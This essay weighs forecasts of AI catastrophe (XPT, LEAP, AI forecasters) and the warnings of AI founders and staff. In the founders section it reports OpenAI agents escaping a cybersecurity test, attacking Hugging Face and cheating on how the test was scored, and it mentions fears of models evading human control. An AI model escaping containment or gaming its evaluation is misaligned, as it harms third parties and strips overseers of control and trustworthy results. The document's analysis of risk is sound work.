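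The results on climate technology also weaken the case for the experts. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, experts predicted a price of $3.50 per kilogram and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. So the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did in both fields, and were closer to the truth only in AI. They may have understood AI better, or they may simply have been optimistic about technology, which turned out to be right for AI.

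The institute also looked for a link between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so these accuracy results don't give an outsider a reason to favor either the more worried or the less worried participants.

Skill and risk estimates could still be related, because luck has a large influence on anyone's score over 38 questions. Suppose that skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores (an invented figure), and that its true correlation with low risk estimates is 0.3. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3 × √0.3, or 0.16, which could easily go undetected in a study of a hundred people. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

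### Why scores reveal little about rare events

Even a much longer record would mainly measure skill at forecasting ordinary events rather than rare dangers, because errors about rare dangers have little effect on the rankings when a test includes both. Under the Brier score, someone who states 10% when the true probability is 1% loses 0.09² = 0.0081 on average. Someone who states 80% when the true probability is 50% loses 0.3² = 0.09, about eleven times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate eleven rare dangers tenfold and lose no more than a rival who once said 80% instead of 50%.

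The Olympiad shows how this can produce a tie. If the institute had scored the medal as a single yes-or-no question, the superforecasters would have received a penalty of 0.95 for their 2.3% forecast, and the experts 0.84 for their 8.6%. The superforecasters could have made up the difference of about 0.12 by saying 1% where the experts said 10% on a dozen events that didn't happen. Two forecasters can therefore have the same average score even though one is better at foreseeing surprises and the other at dismissing false alarms, a difference that matters to anyone worried about extinction.

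The Brier score can favor a forecaster who ruled out a disaster that then happened. Suppose that each year from 2000 to 2020, one person gave a 0% chance that a pandemic would close most of the world's schools that year, and another gave 10%. The first person had a perfect record until it happened in 2020, and finished the 21 years with a total penalty of 1.00. The second person's total was 20 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 1.01, which is slightly worse. Yet a government that had listened to the first person would have made no preparations.

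A logarithmic score treats such cases differently. It depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so anyone who gives 0% to something that then occurs receives an infinite penalty. It also reduces the imbalance between the two mistakes above, from about eleven to one to about three to one. But no scoring rule can make up for a lack of outcomes. Finding out whether to trust the XPT experts' 3% for extinction by AI or the superforecasters' 0.38% would take something like a hundred independent dangers to which the two groups gave these same probabilities. The experts' figure implies about three disasters and the superforecasters' implies 0.4, so if none occurred, the result would favour the superforecasters by about 14 to 1. There are nowhere near a hundred such dangers, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if one of them caused extinction.

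### Forecasts over decades, and odds instead of percentages

Researchers rarely test forecasts made decades ahead because the results take so long to arrive. One exception is a study by Tetlock and colleagues, which the blog Astral Codex Ten calls the lone bright spot. They scored forecasts that specialists and non-specialists had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

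So expert knowledge can be useful over decades, at least on some subjects, which counts against ignoring AI specialists just because 2100 is far away. But nuclear weapons spread slowly, and several countries had already built them by 1988, so specialists could study what those governments had wanted and how long the work had taken. Specialists in AI risk have no past machine takeovers to study, so they are in a worse position than the nuclear experts were, even when forecasting over the same number of years.

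Scores also can't show which way of asking about a tiny risk gives better answers. In the XPT organisers' experiment on college graduates, the version that got far lower answers used both odds and examples of rare events, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The examples could have lowered the answers by suggesting that extinction is about as likely as events that happen to one person in several hundred thousand. If so, people may just have picked a number near those they had read, and the lower answers are no more trustworthy than the higher ones.

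Waiting would not reveal which version worked better, since both answers will score almost perfectly if extinction doesn't happen. The experiment did not include practised forecasters, so it can't show whether a different format would change their low figures. They may be less easily swayed than college graduates, since they are used to thinking in probabilities.

### A panel that answers every month

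The institute's newer project, LEAP, deals with some of these problems by asking the same people, over several years, many questions that will resolve soon. The panel includes 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Introducing LEAP* (2025) divides them into 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. They answer a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly every month, and the institute plans to continue until 2028.

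This panel is a broader group than the XPT's experts, many of whom worked on existential risk. Its advisers include Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. He calls the panel extremely valuable, although he thinks nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of extinction by AI.

In the first three waves, the four kinds of expert had much the same expectations of AI progress. The institute made 408 comparisons between them and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would have produced about 20. So there is little sign that working in industry makes people expect faster progress. But this is weak evidence about company insiders, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts work for one of the five leading AI companies. The comparisons also concern how much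 progress the experts expect, not how dangerous they think AI is.

The panel has repeated the XPT's main mistake. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (The jump was less dramatic than it sounds. A note below the institute's post explains that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.)

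Something similar happened in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The record at 80% success was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

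Panellists have slightly raised their long-range expectations of AI. In summer 2025 and again in Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

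Superforecasters moved their forecasts about twice as far as experts did, as one would hope, since they had underestimated AI by more. By spring 2026 they had come to expect faster progress than the experts did on some questions. They expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while the experts expected this in 2030. If most of the panel were to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, superforecasters expected that to happen in 2047 and experts in 2050. These forecasts are about when AI will reach certain capabilities, not whether it will cause disaster. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

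Forecasts are also easy to misreport, as happened with LEAP. The institute's first report said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prizewinning novels, outdoes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the experts had been asked what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality.

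A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed two mistakes. The closest of three scenarios may still be a poor match, so choosing it doesn't mean that everything in it has happened. Also, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first is sure that "rapid" won't win a majority, and the second thinks it has a 23% chance of winning one. The institute corrected the wording after readers explained the problem.

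### How much depends on the pace of progress

Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about global catastrophe. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians for a catastrophe caused by AI, without any assumption about how fast AI advances:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

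For 2100, the LEAP experts' figure is about twice the superforecasters'. In the XPT in 2022, it was almost six times as high, at 12% against 2.13%. The gap narrowed mostly because the experts' figure is lower, and the most likely reason is that the institute chose different experts. LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists who did not enter their fields because of existential risk, so much of the 2022 gap may have been a selection effect.

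The superforecasters' figure is harder to explain. Their median forecast for catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 2.13% to 2.4% between the two studies, although AI advanced much faster than they had expected. If they had been calm in 2022 mainly because they thought AI would progress slowly, the figure should have risen by more. Perhaps they have become more confident that governments will react, or perhaps a different set of superforecasters answered. They now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, so an expectation of slower progress can't be why they are still less worried.

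Within each group, the assumed speed of AI progress does affect the estimates. The median expert's 5% for 2100 becomes 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Insider.gr reports that assuming rapid progress roughly doubled both groups' estimates, which would put the superforecasters at around 5%. In the rapid case, the median expert also gave 15% for a global catastrophe from any cause and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow case.

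A rough sum shows how beliefs about pace affect the total. LEAP has not published a probability for each scenario, so take the shares of votes as a stand-in, with 23% for rapid progress, 28% for slow and the remaining 49% for something in between. If the in-between case carried a 5% risk (an invented figure), the total would be

0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 5% = 5.3%

This is close to the 5% that the experts gave. Someone who thought rapid progress 60% likely and slow progress 10% likely would get 7.7%, while someone who put them at 5% and 60% would get about 3.5%. Given the panel's conditional figures, the answer must fall between 2% and 10%, whatever someone believes about pace. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred must therefore disagree about something besides pace, such as how hard it is to control a very capable system.

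Strictly speaking, medians cannot be combined like this. Suppose three experts consider slow and rapid progress equally likely and rule out anything in between. The first puts the risk at 0% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, the second at 2% under both, and the third at 3% and 30%. The median is 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid, and averaging the two gives 6%. But the experts' own overall risks are 5%, 2% and 16.5%, with a median of 5%. The gap is small here but could be much larger in a real panel with a few very worried members.

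The conditional figures also don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. Rapid progress might be most likely if great powers are racing each other, and the race itself might cause much of the danger. A law that slowed the technology without ending the race would then cut the risk by less than that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed is dangerous in itself because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity.

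Experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's Delphi study forecast the effect of policy more directly. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five when they assumed "pragmatic mitigations". Catastrophes included a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, as well as deaths and financial losses. The count doesn't show how much each risk fell, since even a risk that went from 11% to 9% would have dropped off the list.

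LEAP's question about smaller disasters will produce a result sooner, but it is unlikely to show who is right about large ones. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, and experts gave 62%. Both groups put the chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 18% for the superforecasters and 16% for the experts, so if the event happens by then, the likelihood ratio between the two groups will be barely above 1. Scoring can only separate groups that gave different answers, and these two disagree mainly about disasters so large that it would be too late to learn from the result.

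Exact definitions can also make an outcome less informative. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so forecasters who had foreseen this kind of intervention got no credit for it.

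### Forecasts made by AI systems

AI systems have also become very good at forecasting ordinary questions. In 2024, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of automatically generated questions about future events, on which expert forecasters beat the best AI model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up. According to Telling the Future (2026), a forecasting newsletter, this means the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI systems and skilled humans. The newsletter adds that partway through the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. Its writer works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but warns that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

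Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has the opposite interest, disputes that the test is fair. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems now answer entirely different questions. The organisers adjust for difficulty, but each adjustment adds uncertainty. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, which predates the July announcement and appeared when superforecasters still led overall, adds that most of the questions scored by then had short deadlines and that many can be answered from data series, where AI has an advantage. These are reasonable objections to the claim of exact equality, but AI was clearly behind two years earlier and is now close.

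More importantly, this skill may not extend to the kind of question that matters here. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with staff at the institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The institute had tested this about a year before the blog's account. Its staff expected gradual improvement, but still thought the systems were worse at these questions than the best superforecasters. To study the problem, the institute is using an open-source version of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with an election.

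AI forecasters, like human ones, have tended to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten lists this forecast among their failures. Some experts see nothing wrong with the forecasters' method, because all AI abilities tend to advance together, so several years of low forecasts may be one mistake repeated across many questions. Others suspect that the usual technique, which starts from how often something has happened before and adjusts slightly, doesn't suit a field that changes this quickly.

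If the second group is right, low estimates of AI risk deserve less trust, because a forecaster who starts from the fact that humanity has never gone extinct will give a low number for the same reason they gave one for the Olympiad. But the failure doesn't show that the risk is high. Faster progress towards powerful AI would also bring defences and warnings sooner, and the XPT's most accurate participants were no more worried than the rest. Telling an AI forecaster to assume a fast pace doesn't help, because, according to staff at the institute, it then raises all its AI estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

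In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, the Tetlock project that Harford wrote about under a slightly different name. Every week several leading AI models each search the web and submit probabilities for disasters of different kinds and sizes, with a short explanation and a list of their main sources. They also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

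Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The estimates from LEAP's experts (0.3% and 2%) and from the superforecasters (0.1% and 0.88%) are below these limits. The models put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

An outsider should not treat this as confirmation. Models that search the web for forecasts of AI catastrophe are likely to find LEAP's figures, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) quotes when introducing AIRO. If they start from those figures and adjust a little, they resemble Goldman's disciples, whose agreement with their guru adds no evidence. The models also learned from much of the same writing, so averaging several of them removes less error than averaging several independent people would. The task also requires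 predicting AI progress, answering conditional questions and looking decades ahead, each of which AI forecasters either do badly or have never shown they can do.

AIRO does make some new tests possible. Human panellists remember questions they have already answered, but researchers can put the same question to fresh copies of a model repeatedly. They could ask some copies for percentages and others for odds, with and without the lightning example, to see which difference in wording changes the answer.

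## How to weigh what founders and company researchers say

Few people outside the field have heard of LEAP or the XPT, and most are more likely to hear about the danger from executives who sell AI, a few famous scientists, or an employee who has just resigned. These speakers know the technology much better than most forecasters do, but many also have money or careers that depend on what the public believes about it.

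### What they have said, and who changed position

Some of the best-known warnings came from people who did not yet have an AI product to sell. Elon Musk said in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, took the opposite view in July 2017, when he called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible".

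Amodei changed his position more than the others in 2026, mostly on what to do about the risk. The 25% risk estimate he gave in September 2025 covered anything from destabilised societies to threats to human existence, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) warned readers against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risk. According to Semafor's summary, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies. By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

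Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons to pace frontier AI development. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models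 from the weak ones of that time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) asked for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also rejected the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice, because people's choices change the odds. His 25% is therefore best read as a guess about how people will behave as well as the technology.

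In September, Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed all of Dario Amodei's plan, and that Musk named no policy. Both had been warning about extinction for more than ten years, so their replies were less of a change than the headlines suggested.

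Three scientists shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and they disagree about the risk. Hinton used to think that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. In 2023 he gave up that view and left Google so that he could speak freely. Yoshua Bengio had expected such machines to take decades or centuries, but International Business Times reports that he said in a TED talk that they may be a few years away. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were on the horizon. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, was never persuaded of the danger and calls the percentages people assign to it gut feelings. Hinton has said the same about his own percentages, so he and LeCun disagree more about the danger than about how well anyone can measure it.

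Hinton and Bengio's changes of mind are better evidence than most of what the executives have said. Neither man had an AI company to promote, and both had to accept that their life's work might be dangerous. But both were reacting to the same sudden progress in language models, and they had known each other for decades, so their warnings are not independent.

### Why a founder might warn

A founder who warns that AI could kill everyone may believe it. If so, he should have been worried before he had a product, should say much the same in private, and should go on saying it when it hurts him. The dates fit this fairly well, since Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon wrote that many executives soften their language for the press, and that he hears the same people express fear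 in private. If the warnings were advertising, the executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. But Coxon is only one witness, and he was trying to persuade people.

*The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an October 2026 Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI disaster. Companies can't use secret plans as advertising, so this is decent evidence that the executives expect serious trouble. But the disaster they had in mind was most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, power or water, which is far less severe than extinction. OpenAI replied that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none of them as inevitable.

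A warning about AI can also advertise a product, because a system powerful enough to end the world should also be able to do ordinary office work. A founder with this motive would stress how powerful AI is, suggest that his own company can handle it, and avoid sounding like a crank. Much of what Amodei says fits this pattern. Quartz said his January essay also read as a "positioning statement", and the blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that it placed Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. CBS News asked him about the charge of "safety theater" in November 2025, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He answered that people could already verify some of his claims and that others would depend on the future.

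Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond favorably to such practices too. He values this because it pushes rivals to copy them. But it also gives a company a reason to appear worried about AI whether or not it is.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi offers the best argument against the advertising explanation. AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, and the most worried employees often feel they have to resign before they can speak. A company that wanted to spread fear would let them talk, so this counts strongly against a crude version of the theory. It doesn't rule out a subtler version, because a marketing department might welcome a chief executive who says the danger is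 grave but manageable, and dread an employee like Hubinger, who says the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

The warnings have not visibly hurt Anthropic's valuation. Investors valued the company at $61 billion when Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) profiled the company's founder, and at $965 billion in its last private funding round. By September 2026 Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Fast-growing revenue probably explains most of this rise, so it doesn't show that the warnings raised the valuation. But it does suggest that Amodei could warn of catastrophe at little financial cost.

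Some critics think Amodei's real aim is to get governments to shut out the competition. A founder with that aim would support rules his company already follows and resist anything stricter. Anthropic did promise to admit embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with the same kind of access as employees) and then asked governments to require the same of its rivals. In October 2026 someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Zvi's *AI #191* describes it as similar to but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already under discussion.

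A founder who sincerely feared AI would adopt a safeguard he believed in and want his rivals to adopt it too, and he might prefer a weak law that could pass to a strong one that couldn't. These acts therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A better test would be a rule that hurt its proposer more than anyone else. Amodei's speed limits don't clearly qualify, because they would bind the companies furthest ahead but also stop the others from catching up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

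The last explanation is protection against later blame. Someone with this motive would put the warning on record, keep it vague, attach conditions and give no number. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed publicly in October 2026, fits this description closely. It warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Because this warning gives no probability, a company that put the chance at one in 100,000 could print it too.

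Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains that US law requires companies to disclose risks before they sell shares to the public. Long lists are routine, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's list was still unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, or 28%. Musk's SpaceX, under the same law, used 38 pages out of more than 250, or 15% at most. Anthropic's lawyers evidently had some choice about how much to include, but an AI company may have more ways to be sued. The prospectus also promotes the company as well as protecting it, since it suggests that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with AI risk, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) notes.

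### Sincere people can be wrong

A sincere founder can still be wrong. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who works on nuclear and cyber risks, told Scripps News that making a machine do what no machine has done before is seductive. He thinks people who have had that experience easily come to expect limitless and even catastrophic progress. The journalist Cade Metz also suspects ambition. Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, quotes him as saying that founders who warn about AI believe they alone can build it safely, which gives them a reason to race ahead. A founder can believe this sincerely, but he also has a motive not to examine the belief too closely.

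Both doubts weaken the evidence, and a small calculation shows by how much. (All the figures are invented.) Suppose a founder would come to believe in a serious danger with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.3 if it were not, so that knowing his belief would double an outsider's odds. Suppose also that founders who believe in the danger warn the public 90% of the time, and that those who don't believe in it warn 60% of the time for commercial reasons. The probability of a warning is then

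0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78 if the danger is real, and

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 if it is not.

The likelihood ratio is 0.78 / 0.69, or about 1.13, which raises an estimate of 10% only to about 11%. The founder's statement is much weaker evidence than the founder's belief would be, because so many people without that belief would have said the same thing.

Reassurance deserves the same suspicion as warnings. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train AI, so Jensen Huang would have reason to call Hinton's figure unscientific even if it were a good estimate. Zuckerberg was also reassuring the public about a technology his company was developing. While LeCun worked at Meta, he argued that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence, even though Meta was spending billions on them, which is some evidence that he was sincere. He has since left to start a company with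 a different approach, so the same argument now promotes his own work.

People with nothing to sell also have biases. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote a book about prediction, told The Irish Times that predictions tend to be wishful and that for some people the warnings may be partly a marketing strategy. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, though she also says the wide range of predictions shows that everyone is clueless. Her suspicion of motives can be a reason to give a warning less weight, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

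### What people gave up

Someone who doesn't believe AI is dangerous can easily warn about it, but is less likely to give up a lot of money to do so. Coxon gave up a salary, and any shares he had not yet earned, at a company that was preparing to list on the stock market. He also became famous when his first post got 169 million views, but he could hardly have counted on that. In a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon counted three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Either way, Bremmer's objection is about how much Coxon knew and gives no reason to doubt his sincerity.

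Robert O'Callahan also resigned, from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. Only some reasons for leaving bear on extinction. According to Down To Earth, Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it permitted "killer drones", and a person could object to those while thinking extinction impossible.

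Suppose, to continue the invented example, that 5% of employees who believe in the danger resign over it, and that 0.5% of the others resign in a similar way for some other reason. With the same probabilities of belief as before, a given employee resigns with probability 0.032 if the danger is real and 0.0185 if it isn't. The ratio is now 1.73, which would raise a 10% probability of danger to about 16%. No sacrifice could raise the ratio above 2, because a sacrifice is evidence only that the employee believes in the danger, and even knowing that for certain would give a ratio of 2.

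The people who stay are also evidence. By the same figures, each person who stays lowers the odds by about 1.4%, so about forty colleagues who independently decided to stay would cancel out the evidence from one who left. But staying is ambiguous evidence, since Hubinger shares Coxon's fears and still works at Anthropic.

Employees give up less by signing a letter than by resigning. In July 2026, hundreds of AI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for a slowdown. Signing as a large group protected each of them, though they did risk some of their own money, because a slowdown could lower the value of their shares. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and Zvi writes in *AI #190* that it gave no good explanation. If staff at the companies suspect that the three were fired for speaking up, some will keep quiet, and outsiders will learn less about their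 views from their silence.

Companies have given up commercial advantages too. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* notes that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns. OpenAI also held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Altman signalled he would not go ahead with the company's share listing as the safety risks mounted. These decisions gave rivals time to catch up, so OpenAI probably thought it had a real problem. But a model that breaks into other companies' computers also exposes its maker to lawsuits and frightens off customers, so OpenAI would have had good reason to stop even if extinction were impossible. The pause is strong evidence that the company could not reliably control its newest models, which is one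 premise of the case for extinction risk.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, who can embarrass it. Amodei writes that at many points it gave up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though he is not an impartial judge. But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change reveals little about what Anthropic's leaders believe, because a company would want to drop such a pledge if it had stopped believing in the danger, or if it still believed in it but feared a careless rival more. The change does show that they were unwilling to remain bound by the company's most expensive promise.

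None of the founders has made the largest sacrifice, which would be to stop building advanced AI, and many people conclude that they can't really believe their own warnings. Down To Earth lists three reasons a believer might give for continuing: the benefits could outweigh the risk, nobody can learn to make dangerous systems safe without building them, and a less responsible company would otherwise build them first. Véliz adds that rich executives may think their fortunes and bunkers will protect them, in which case they could believe in the danger and still accept it on everyone else's behalf. Geoffrey Irving rejects the argument about rivals and, according to SMARTmania, thinks the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem and could stop unilaterally.

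Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years. We would expect this from a company that thought the danger from AI was imaginary, and equally from one that thought it was real and wanted to win the race. The spending clearly shows that Anthropic's founders intend to keep building AI, but it is poor evidence of what they believe about the danger.

### Who goes to work at an AI company

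Suppose that 5% of engineers think AI has a serious chance of causing extinction, and that they are four times as likely as other engineers to join a company known for worrying about this. Then 20 worried engineers join for every 95 others, so they make up 20 / (20 + 95), or about 17%, of the staff. Concern is more than three times as common at the company as among engineers generally, even though nobody learned anything about the risk by working there.

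Anthropic almost certainly attracts people in this way. Its founders told Vox, for *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, that they left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first. Amodei's account of why recruits choose Anthropic is direct evidence that this continues. Many recruits will also have formed their views from the same books and essays. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, led them to join the field.

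Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to help build it. Suppose the worried 5% consists of two groups. Three in every 100 engineers put the risk at about 10% and are four times as likely to join as unworried engineers, while two in every 100 put it at about 90% and are only a quarter as likely to join. The first group then makes up 12 / 107.5, or about 11%, of the staff, compared with 3% of all engineers, and the second makes up 0.5 / 107.5, or about 0.5%, compared with 2%.

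This might be why several well-known insiders gave similar figures. Hubinger says more than 10%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. Irving, who has left both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%. There are exceptions, such as Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who gives a conditional estimate of 70%. Four people are also too few to establish a pattern, and former employees may be gloomier in public only because they are freer to talk.

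Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times. This may be because people grow more worried as they learn more, or because the earliest employees were already worried when they joined. Anthropic was then small and had little besides its mission to offer, so its first employees probably were worried from the start, and many of them will now be senior. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by asking new employees for an estimate of the risk and asking the same people again every year, including those who leave.

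### The Palisade interviews

Much of what the public has heard from insiders comes from Palisade Research's video interviews with twelve current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released in autumn 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that they include Irving and Nanda, and that Nanda called his own figure of 10% "ridiculously high". Kokotajlo said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

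Palisade acknowledges that the twelve are not a representative sample. SMARTmania says that it approached people through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. It filmed 22 interviews and had released 12. Only one of the twelve, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked for Anthropic, and he is the executive director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit whose stated mission is to prevent AI agents from permanently taking power away from people. Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon.

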